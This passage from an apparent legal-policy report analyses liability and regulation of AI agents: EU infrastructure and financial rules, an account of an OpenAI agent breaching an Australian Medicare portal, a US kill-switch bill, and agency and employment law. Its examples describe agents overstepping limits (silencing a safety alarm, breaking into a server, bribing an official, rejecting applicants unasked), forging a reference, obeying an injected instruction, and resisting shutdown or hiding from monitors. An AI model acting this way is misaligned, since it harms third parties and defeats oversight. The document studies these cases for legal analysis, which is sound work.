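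The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers threats other than cyberattacks, such as floods and sabotage. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the critical operators in 11 sectors, and most duties start ten months after a government notifies an operator. The operator must then assess its risks at least every four years, take measures to withstand them and report significant disruptions within 24 hours. It may also request background checks on people in sensitive jobs, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent with the same access.

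### Banks and their technology suppliers

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, a bank remains fully responsible for work it outsources and must keep a register of its technology contracts. If an agent supports an important function such as payments, the contract must let the bank and its regulators inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for leaving that supplier. A small bank couldn't normally get such terms from a large AI laboratory on its own, but DORA requires every bank in the EU to ask for them.

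Banks must also report major incidents faster. The first report is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it.

DORA also allows the EU's financial supervisors to oversee critical technology suppliers directly. They decide which suppliers are critical based on how many financial firms depend on each one, how important those firms are and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A lead overseer can then demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. It can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for obstructing its inquiries, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier.

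The first list, in November 2025, contained 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was AI models.

### Safety components under the AI Act

Point 2 of Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines would apply this entry only if the deployer is an operator that its government has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. The law firm adds that operators need not tell a vendor about their designation and can instead ask for high-risk compliance when they buy.

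In its draft examples, the European Commission treats an AI pressure sensor in a water system as a safety component, but not predictive maintenance if the infrastructure can operate safely without it. The distinction can be fine. A system that detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions about shutdowns is high-risk, whereas one that flags anomalies for a human operator to check is not.

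The omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) limits safety functions to those the developer intends, and excludes systems meant only for automation or efficiency. But the amended Article 3(14), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, keeps an alternative test that covers a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

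A utility could use that alternative to argue that its scheduling agent is a safety component. But Annex III still requires the developer to have intended the system for that use, and this vendor sold it as a planning tool. So the law would probably classify an AI pressure sensor as high-risk but not the agent that can switch it off.

### When the agent disables an alarm

Suppose the utility installs its agent in January 2028, after the AI Act's high-risk rules have started to apply, and tells it to reduce overtime. One low-pressure alarm has gone off falsely 14 times in a month, and each time a crew went out at night. The agent marks the alarm as "under maintenance", which silences it. The pump fails on a Friday night in February, and the utility finds out at 6 a.m. on Saturday, when residents start calling. By then 40,000 people have no water. The water returns at 3 p.m. A bakery has to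 close for the day and loses €3,000.

If the law stays as it is and the utility is a designated critical operator, these duties follow:

| Who | Duty | Deadline | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | NIS2 early warning | 6 a.m. Sunday | Yes |
| Utility | NIS2 notification, with a first assessment | 6 a.m. Tuesday | Yes |
| Utility | NIS2 final report, with the likely cause | One month after the notification | Yes |
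| Utility | Informing customers under NIS2 | Without undue delay | Yes, where appropriate |
| Utility | First notice under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive | 6 a.m. Sunday | Probably, unless the authorities treat the failure as purely a cybersecurity matter |
| Utility | Detailed report under the same directive | Within a month | Same condition |
| Utility | Informing the vendor and the market surveillance authority under the AI Act | Immediately | Only if the agent is high-risk and the incident is serious |
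| Vendor | Serious-incident report under the AI Act | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure; usually 15 days for other serious incidents | Same condition |
| Vendor | Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Only if the event severely affected the product's security |
| Laboratory | Report under the code of practice for AI models | Two days after learning that its model was involved | Only for a systemic-risk model, and if the disruption was serious and irreversible |
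| Utility | Data-protection notice | 72 hours | Only if the incident put personal data at risk |

The utility must also restore the supply, and its management must make sure that the agent can't silence another alarm. NIS2 covers incidents that could cause severe disruption, so the utility might have had to report the silenced alarm even if the pump had kept working.

The water was back by Saturday afternoon, so the disruption was probably not irreversible. The utility would therefore file up to five reports, while the vendor and the laboratory may owe none, even though the same agent could be running at 30 other utilities. According to Orrick, if the high-risk rules did apply and one company had made both the model and the agent, that company would report to the AI Office.

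Most of the utility's reports contain the same facts. Conventus Law describes a proposal for a single entry point, under the EU's cybersecurity agency, where one notification could satisfy NIS2, DORA, data-protection law and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. On 21 October, member states agreed their position on simpler cyber reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the change is not yet law. It would save the utility some work but would not require the vendor to report anything.

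### The United States and Australia

The United States regulates infrastructure sector by sector. Electricity companies must meet cybersecurity standards. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and update their emergency plans every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency also required states to check water systems' cybersecurity, but withdrew the requirement in 2023 after several states and industry groups sued.

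The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require organisations in many sectors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, once the cybersecurity agency CISA issues detailed rules. CISA missed the original deadline of October 2025. Unlike NIS2, the law covers only events that jeopardise a system "without lawful authority", so a utility could argue that it need not report an incident caused by an agent using access the utility gave it.

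Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives operators 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly affects an essential service, and 72 hours for less serious ones. As in Europe, the duty belongs to whoever is responsible for the infrastructure.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an outside company's agent caused a breach in Australia that only that company was in a position to know about. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

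OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

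| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing past training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
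| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations, and three other government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

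Infrastructure law would have done little to shorten the delay. A duty on Services Australia could not start before it knew of the breach, and OpenAI would not have had that duty because it didn't operate the portal. If OpenAI had been under a 24-hour duty to warn the victim, the Australian government would have known by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. Even that duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, because reporting deadlines usually run from when a company becomes aware of a breach. To detect the breach sooner, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents more closely while they worked.

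The government was also slow, taking nine days to get a warning from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. A designated contact point could have shortened that delay. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and added momentum to plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Shutdown orders

An American bill would put duties directly on the developer. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, cut off particular users and shut the systems down completely. It would apply to any system trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

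Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill gives only the Secretary of Homeland Security this power, although Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) suggests that all three officials could give such orders.

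A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. No reply from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who decides, what gets switched off and when a shutdown is justified. This bill is fairly clear about who decides but much vaguer about when a shutdown is justified. It defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and one of its examples is a system that alters safety restrictions without authorisation. The utility's agent altered a safety restriction, but it was pursuing the goal it had been given, which was to reduce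 overtime. The definition also sets no minimum level of harm, so harmless odd behaviour could in principle justify an order.

Shutting down a model could itself cause an infrastructure failure. If 30 utilities used the same model, switching it off because of one silenced alarm would leave all of them without their scheduling agent. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider this risk and the option of moving operations to a backup system. An order suspending one customer's access would usually be more sensible than an order shutting down the model.

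The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The second limit could also exclude the Medicare breach, because that agent was internal. Even if the bill had applied, it would have required OpenAI to inform the US government but not the Australian government.

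In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January.

### Victims and sectors the rules leave out

Infrastructure law gives the bakery little help, because any fine goes to the state and NIS2 gives customers no right to compensation. A breach of NIS2 might help to show that the utility was careless, but the bakery has lost only money, so its negligence claim would face the same difficulties as the barn's in the wedding planner's case.

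The rules also apply only to listed sectors, and the wedding planner's business isn't in any of them. NIS2 does cover online marketplaces, so the marketplace whose agent charged merchants for refunds could have security duties if it is large enough. But one of the thresholds for reporting is a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and 60 refunds would probably not reach it.

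Small operators may be unable to do what the rules expect of them. A water company with 60 employees can restrict an agent's access, but it can't test a frontier model or find out how its developer has recently changed it.

Supporters of infrastructure regulation can reply that governments should designate the leading AI laboratories directly. DORA already allows this if enough financial firms come to depend on a laboratory. Some laboratories may already fall under NIS2, because its definition of cloud computing is broad enough to include some software offered online. Regulators have also started to question developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

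Designating AI developers as critical suppliers would put security duties on the companies best able to test and monitor the models, and small utilities would not each have to negotiate with them. But DORA selects suppliers by how much financial firms depend on them, not by how dangerous their systems are, so a laboratory with a very capable unreleased model and no financial customers would not qualify.

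NIS2 is also limited because Article 23 requires a company to report only incidents that significantly affect the provision of its own services. OpenAI's services ran normally when its agent entered the Medicare portal, so even if OpenAI had been designated, it could have argued that it had nothing to report. Designation would therefore need a different reporting trigger, based on the harm a company's systems do to other people. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would more directly require developers to report safety incidents involving their models.

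## The agent as a quasi-employee whose employer answers for it

A business that used its AI agent with reasonable care may owe nothing to a stranger whom the agent harms. But if a delivery driver carelessly runs over a cyclist, the driver's employer has to pay, however well it chose and trained the driver. Some legal scholars want the same or a similar rule for AI agents.

Suppose a cleaning company with 80 staff wants a contract to clean twelve schools, worth €400,000 a year. The sales director gives an AI agent an email account and a €5,000 budget, and tells it to win the contract. The agent submits a bid that includes a glowing reference from a hospital that has never used the company. It then pays €2,000 to the purchasing manager of the trust that runs the schools, and records the payment as a consultancy fee. The company wins. Six months later the trust discovers all this, cancels the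 contract and spends an extra €30,000 on emergency cleaners.

Nobody at the company asked for a bribe or a false reference, but that would be a poor defence if a human salesperson had used one.

### Why the employer should pay

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, describes AI agents as "judgment-proof", meaning that a victim who won a case against one would collect nothing. Unless somebody behind the agent pays, the victim bears the loss. Lior argues that whoever controls the agent should pay, for much the same reasons Traynor gave in the exploding-bottle case for making manufacturers pay. An old argument from fairness also holds that a business that sends others out to do risky work, and keeps the profit, should bear the cost when the work goes wrong.

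Ayres and Balkin (2024) add in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Schneier makes the same point about companies that replace writers with AI.

The employment model would also make the trust's case much simpler. The trust would have to show what the agent did and who it was working for, but not how a language model came to invent a hospital's opinion.

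### Authority and loyalty in agency law

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. The leading American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which requires both the principal and the agent to consent to the relationship.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, including any steps the task requires. A salesperson told to win the schools contract can write a bid and visit the schools. Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe because of the principal's own conduct. If the director had privately set a minimum price of €380,000 and the salesperson offered €350,000, the company would normally have to honour the lower price, because it had presented the salesperson as someone who could negotiate.

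The agent owes the principal duties in return. The duty of care requires the competence and diligence normal for the work. The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a buyer sends an agent to purchase 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the buyer for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that the duty of loyalty means principals don't have to list every such trick in their instructions. Agents must also obey lawful instructions and report facts that the principal would want to know.

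These duties protect the cleaning company rather than the trust. To recover its €30,000 from the company as an employer, the trust would have to rely on vicarious liability.

### Control, scope and the frolic

Vicarious liability covers employees but generally not independent contractors, such as a firm that repairs a company's roof. Courts distinguish the two mainly by control. Lior cites factors from the 1958 edition of the Restatement, including how far the employer controls the details of the work, how much skill the job requires, how long the relationship lasts and whether the two sides believe they are employer and employee.

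Lior thinks an AI agent meets most of these criteria, but this is less certain when a business rents the agent. The cleaning company sets the goals, but the vendor decides how the agent pursues them and can change that with an update, so the arrangement also looks a little like hiring a contractor.

The employee must also have been acting within the scope of employment. Under the 2006 Restatement, this covers assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers call such conduct a "frolic", after *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English case about a cart that knocked down a pedestrian. The judge said that a master is liable for a servant who takes a detour while on the master's business, but not for one who is "going on a frolic of his own".

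An employee's act is not a frolic merely because the employer had forbidden it. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although the company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because the driver had been competing for passengers on its behalf.

### Why the doctrine does not reach software

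According to a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Programs are instead "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and if one malfunctions, even unpredictably, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

The comment does not bind courts, and it describes programs as instruments "at present". Kolt notes that the comment cites a single article in support and omits earlier work on the other side. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compared AI agents in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. That comparison is now outdated, but Kolt lists several people who still defend the comment's conclusion, including Shawn Bayern, who argues that agency law needlessly complicates the response to algorithms that behave unexpectedly. Matthew Scherer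 replies that agency law already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes defy their instructions.

Even a court that disregarded the comment would have to find that the agent committed a wrong before holding the employer vicariously liable, because vicarious liability passes an employee's liability on to the employer. In a 2009 decision that Lior quotes, an appeals court in Washington, DC, held that "the master's liability is limited to that of the servant". A program owes nobody a duty of care and cannot be careless in the legal sense. A court that took this literally would conclude that the cleaning company's agent did nothing wrong and that the company therefore owes nothing as its employer.

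California's AB 316 does not solve this problem, because it only removes a defence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let job applicants argue that a software vendor was the agent of employers. The case is no precedent for treating software as an agent, because the alleged agent was the vendor itself.

### Agents without personality

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed one way round the Restatement. The law could treat a program as a "constructive" agent, applying agency rules to it even though it never agreed to anything. The program would not need to be a legal person. On this view, the case for agency law becomes stronger as programs become more autonomous, so a spreadsheet could remain an instrument while the cleaning company's sales agent would not.

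This approach can help the deployer in contract cases. If a program is only an instrument, the company may be bound by any contract the program makes. Under agency law, the company could avoid being bound by an offer to clean twelve schools for €1 a year, because the trust could not reasonably believe that anyone had authorised it.

Chopra and White were less definite about accidents. According to Lior, they compared liability for artificial agents to liability for animals, children, prisoners, slaves and extremely hazardous activities, and thought the hardest problem was choosing which body of case law to apply. The choice matters because liability depends on carelessness under some of those rules but not others.

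Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an agent's conduct to people through agency law achieves the practical effects of legal personhood without its moral implications. They also propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule.

### Judging the act as if a person had done it

A simpler solution is to ask whether the conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that a business using autonomous technology much as it would use a human helper should be as liable for the technology as it would be for the helper. Courts would compare the technology's performance with a human's at first, and with that of similar technology once machines outperformed people at the task.

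Treating the agent as an employee works well for the false reference. A salesperson who invented a hospital's opinion would have deceived the trust, and the company would answer for the agent just as it would for the salesperson. The approach works less well when an agent does something no employee could do. The wedding planner's agent sent two million requests to the barn's booking site in a weekend, and there is no ordinary standard of care for an assistant who can do that.

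Ayres and Balkin offer a broader version for rules that depend on a state of mind. Deceit, for example, normally requires that a person knew their statement was false or did not care whether it was true. They point out that the law already has two ways to deal with minds it can't inspect. It can ascribe an intention to someone, as when it assumes people intend the near-certain results of their actions. Or it can ignore intention and measure conduct against an objective standard, usually reasonableness.

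One proposal would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. If a rule requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use AI programs would instead have to meet a standard of reasonableness.

The law protects people who meant no harm because a speaker who fears being sued over an honest mistake may stay silent, which is a loss to society. Partly for this reason, the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors in threat cases must prove the speaker's state of mind. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply a subjective test to it. A company may still become more cautious about what it lets its program write, which is largely what Ayres and Balkin want.

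The proposal leaves open whose conduct the objective standard applies to. If a court applies it to the agent's act, the cleaning company is liable even if it was careful, because no reasonable salesperson invents a reference. If the court applies it to the company, the trust has to prove careless management, as in any negligence case. Ayres and Balkin support the first reading when they compare users of AI to principals who answer for their agents. But they also write that holding AI agents to objective standards "means holding the people and organizations" behind them to reasonable care. Only the first reading gives victims the claim they would have against an employer for an employee's act.

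### Strict liability of the principal

Lior avoids this uncertainty by making the principal strictly liable. On this view, nobody has to establish that the software committed a wrong, because the principal's liability is primary rather than vicarious. The difference might matter to the cleaning company, though not to the trust. Lior notes that an insurance policy may cover only one kind of liability, and an employer can sometimes recover its money from an employee at fault but not from a program.

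Strict liability affects both how carefully a business uses its agents and how much it uses them. Suppose the cleaning company's agent sends sales emails that earn an average of 10 cents each. Even with every reasonable precaution, one email in 100,000 contains an error that costs a stranger €20,000, so each email causes an average loss of 20 cents. Under negligence law, the careful company pays none of this and keeps sending emails. Under strict liability, it loses an average of 10 cents per email, so it stops sending them or finds a better agent.

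The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee would accept vicarious liability only where an AI system operates autonomously in a critical role or is likely to impose the cost of its failures on others. In other cases, he fears that strict rules would discourage useful products. Lior answers that nobody can draw this line clearly, and that a system whose reasoning is opaque can impose costs on others in either case. The email example supports Lior, since hardly anyone would call sales emails critical.

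Finding the principal is harder, and Lior rejects any fixed rule for it. She would look at who could supervise, monitor and direct the agent in each case. If a security robot runs over a toddler in a shopping centre's car park, the principal is probably the shopping centre, which chose the robot's route. If the robot's designer knew the software was faulty and failed to update it, the designer is a principal too. If there are several principals, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If the agent was hacked and the hacker can't be found, Lior would look to the designer or manufacturer, because an ordinary owner has little power to prevent hacking.

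This brings back some of the dispute that strict liability is supposed to avoid. The trust might have to prove who had enough control, even though it would not have to prove carelessness. The cleaning company would point to the vendor's design, and the vendor would point to the sales director's instructions.

The proposal could also be harsh on private users. If the piano teacher's household agent burst a pipe and flooded the flat below, Lior's test might make her the principal, although she makes no profit from the agent and knows nothing about supervising software. The arguments for employers' liability are much stronger against businesses, so a legislator could reasonably limit the rule to them.

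### Careful selection, training and supervision

Employers can also be liable for their own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising someone. Ayres and Balkin would extend this to people who negligently use a badly trained or poorly controlled AI program. They would require the highest standard of care where the agent does work that carries fiduciary duties, such as managing a client's savings.

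For the cleaning company, careful selection could mean testing the agent on mock tenders, including one that an honest bid would lose. Training might cover the company's rules on gifts and references, with examples. Supervision could mean having a person approve every payment to an outsider and check each reference against the customer list. These precautions are inexpensive, and either the payment approvals or the reference checks would probably have prevented some of the harm to the trust.

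Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, if a helper unlawfully harms someone while doing the job, the court presumes that the employer chose or supervised the helper carelessly. The employer avoids liability if it proves that it took proper care, or that the harm would have happened even with such care. Because the helper need not have been at fault, the rule fits software better than American vicarious liability does. But its wording covers only human helpers, so a court would have to extend it to AI agents by analogy.

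A duty of supervision is easier to defend politically than strict liability because a company pays only if it did something wrong, but that also means it does not help the victim of a careful company. Kolt argues that traditional monitoring might fail when agents work at great speed and scale or act in surprising ways. If the sales agent sends 3,000 emails in a weekend and the director reads a random 30, the director has only a 1% chance of seeing the one with the false reference.

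### Is a bribe within the scope of employment?

Employers are less readily liable for an employee's deliberate wrongs than for careless ones. According to Lior's summary of American law, an employer is normally liable for an employee's intentional tort only if the employer authorised the conduct, the conduct arose naturally from the job, or the employee meant to serve the employer.

A human salesperson who invented a reference to win the schools contract would easily meet the last condition, because the lie was part of the bid they had been assigned. The bribe is a little harder to classify, because the company may have banned bribery in its staff handbook and no honest employer regards it as part of selling. But *Limpus* suggests that a ban makes no difference if the employee broke it to get the employer more business. English courts now ask whether the wrong was closely connected with what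 the employer had authorised the employee to do. A payment from the sales budget to the person choosing the winning bid probably passes that test.

If the same tests apply to the AI agent, both acts fall within its scope, perhaps more clearly than a salesperson's would, because a salesperson might have been after a commission and the agent had none to earn. Lior calls the typical danger of AI agents "excessive loyalty", meaning that an agent takes extreme measures to complete its task. Lior's example is a robot that was asked to touch its left ear with its right hand and tried to reach the ear through its own head.

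Lior goes further and argues that an AI agent can never leave the scope of its employment because, unlike a human employee, it has no private life and is at work from the moment someone switches it on. The law professor Margaret Jane Radin made a similar point in 2000, writing that outside science fiction, a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own".

This is too confident for current agents. Suppose a rival had hidden an instruction in the tender documents, and the agent had obeyed it by emailing the rival the cleaning company's customer list. Or suppose the agent had used the company's servers for a project unrelated to the bid. Neither act would have served the company's purposes. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, so such cases may be rare. When they happen, a strict reading of the scope test would leave the victim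 without a claim against the employer, even though the victim is no more to blame than the trust was.

One answer is to define scope by the access the company gave the agent. The company would then be liable for whatever the agent did with the company's email account, budget and servers, whether or not the company benefited. That would go beyond the rule for human employees. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who leaked his colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge, although his job had given him access to the data. But the court relied on his personal motive, and an agent has no grudge to show that it was acting for itself rather than for the company.

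Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects to the whole approach because he thinks agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most autonomous. He argues that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. The objection is good in contract law but weaker in tort, because the scope of employment is wider than authority. An employer can be liable for an act it never authorized, as when a bus driver blocked the road in 1862.

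The deployer's liability is still uncertain in practice. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a founder who has AI agents run a start-up without human oversight, and asks whether the agent that prepares glowing forecasts for investors has committed fraudulent misrepresentation. Kolt doesn't give a firm answer, partly because it is hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for what an autonomous program did. Criminal law has a similar difficulty. Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery covers bribes by a "person" who performs services for a company, and an AI agent is not a person.

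### Where an agent differs from an employee

The employment model assumes that employers can learn what their workers are like, tell them what to do and expect their loyalty. Kolt uses agency law as a framework to show how each of these becomes harder with AI agents, without claiming that agency law applies to them.

Hidden information is a familiar problem with human staff. A job candidate knows more than the employer about their own weaknesses and, once hired, about how they really spend the day. Similarly, the cleaning company may be unable to find out beforehand whether its AI agent will invent references in an unfamiliar kind of tender, and afterwards the director sees only that the company won. Agency law deals with this problem by requiring agents to disclose important facts that they know or should know. But it is unclear what it would mean for a program to "know" that a reference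 is false, and researchers have found that AI systems can withhold information strategically.

Instructions are always incomplete, too. In an example Kolt takes from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which products the agent may sell, to whom or by what means. A human agent has to interpret such an order reasonably and sometimes has to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. Such training would have helped if it had led the sales agent to ask before paying the purchasing manager, but an agent that asks about every email doesn't save its user any time.

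An AI agent may also favor its developer over its user. Lior sees little need for a duty of loyalty, because an AI agent has no interests of its own that could conflict with its principal's. Kolt answers that profit-seeking companies build these agents, so the developer's interests may conflict with the principal's. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's developer has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

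Jotwell's review of Kolt's article asks whether words such as "loyalty" make sense for software, or whether the real problem is a badly defined objective, a sloppy prompt or poor programming. The developer's commercial choice explains the $450 purchase better than disloyal software does. That is a reason to put the duty on the developer, but the user's loss is just as real.

*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers that keep a hidden influence over agents working for someone else. Existing agency law has no obvious place for these developers. According to The Regulatory Review, Lee argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users and third parties, and proposes adapting fiduciary duties such as loyalty to cover shadow principals.

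A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to consent or an unforeseen emergency prevents the two from communicating, but an AI agent may routinely create several helpers. If one of them had written the false reference, the cleaning company could hardly claim that it had never hired that helper, though the director might not know the helper had existed.

Employees also have their own reasons to behave. A salesperson who pays a bribe risks dismissal, debt and prison. Kolt doubts that financial rewards or penalties would work on an AI agent, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law. Under the employment model, only the employer is under pressure to prevent misconduct. A cleaning company that has to pay the trust €30,000 can switch vendors or add an approval step, but it can't retrain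 the model.

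## What employment law requires when an agent recruits or manages people

Scholars compare an AI agent to an employee to decide who pays when it harms a third party. Employment law, by contrast, gives the agent no legal status and protects the people who work alongside it, take orders from it or apply to it for a job.

### Why an agent is not a worker

The EU's Court of Justice gave the standard European definition of a worker in *Lawrie-Blum* (1986): a person who, for a certain time, performs services for someone else, under that person's direction and in return for pay. The cleaning company's sales agent performed services under the sales director's direction, but it is not a person and nobody pays it, since the subscription fee goes to the vendor.

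American law reaches the same result. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, defines an employee as "an individual employed by an employer". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about torture, the US Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, EU law does not recognise agents as legal persons either, and attributes their actions to people or organisations, generally the deployer.

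Few people would want agents to count as employees, since software doesn't need a minimum wage or holidays. But excluding them can hurt humans. Title VII applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, and the federal age discrimination law only to those with at least 20. If a firm with 22 employees replaced eight of them with agents, the other 14 would eventually lose the protection of both laws, no matter how many agents the firm used. State law often covers smaller firms, but not everywhere.

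### The AI Act's entry for employment

Point 4(a) of Annex III to the AI Act covers targeted job advertising, the screening of CVs and the evaluation of candidates. Point 4(b) covers decisions on terms of work, promotion and dismissal, as well as allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits and monitoring and evaluating workers.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* summarises the examples under point 4(b) as including tools that allocate work. The Act is narrower. An agent that gives the best rounds to drivers who rarely refuse a job falls under point 4(b), but one that gives each parcel to the nearest free van probably does not.

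According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a manager's involvement affects the classification only by helping to show that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. Article 6(3) exempts such systems unless they profile people, and it is hard to rank job applicants without profiling them.

Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). Freshfields, a law firm, finds it unclear whether this duty stands alone or depends on existing national procedures. It seems to stand alone, because the Article uses the words "shall inform" and refers to national procedures only "where applicable". If it depended on those procedures, staff in a firm without a works council or union might not be informed.

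The Act sets a minimum level of protection for workers. Article 2(11), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. According to the European Commission's *Recital 92* page, older duties to inform and consult staff also continue. These duties can apply to systems that are not high-risk.

Job applicants are not yet workers, so they depend on Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a system on the Annex III list helps make decisions about them. Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. If an applicant first suspects bias after seven months, the logs may already have been deleted. None of these duties starts before December 2027.

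### Decisions that a person must make

Other EU law already limits what an agent may decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example, and Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers. The right has exceptions for explicit consent and for decisions that are necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

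The engineering company probably breached Article 22 when its office agent rejected 270 applicants without being asked. Having the manager click "approve" on each rejection might have made little difference. In the *Schufa* case of 2023, which Chambers cites, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if it determines the outcome. The applicants could claim compensation under the GDPR, but they would have to show that the breach had harmed them.

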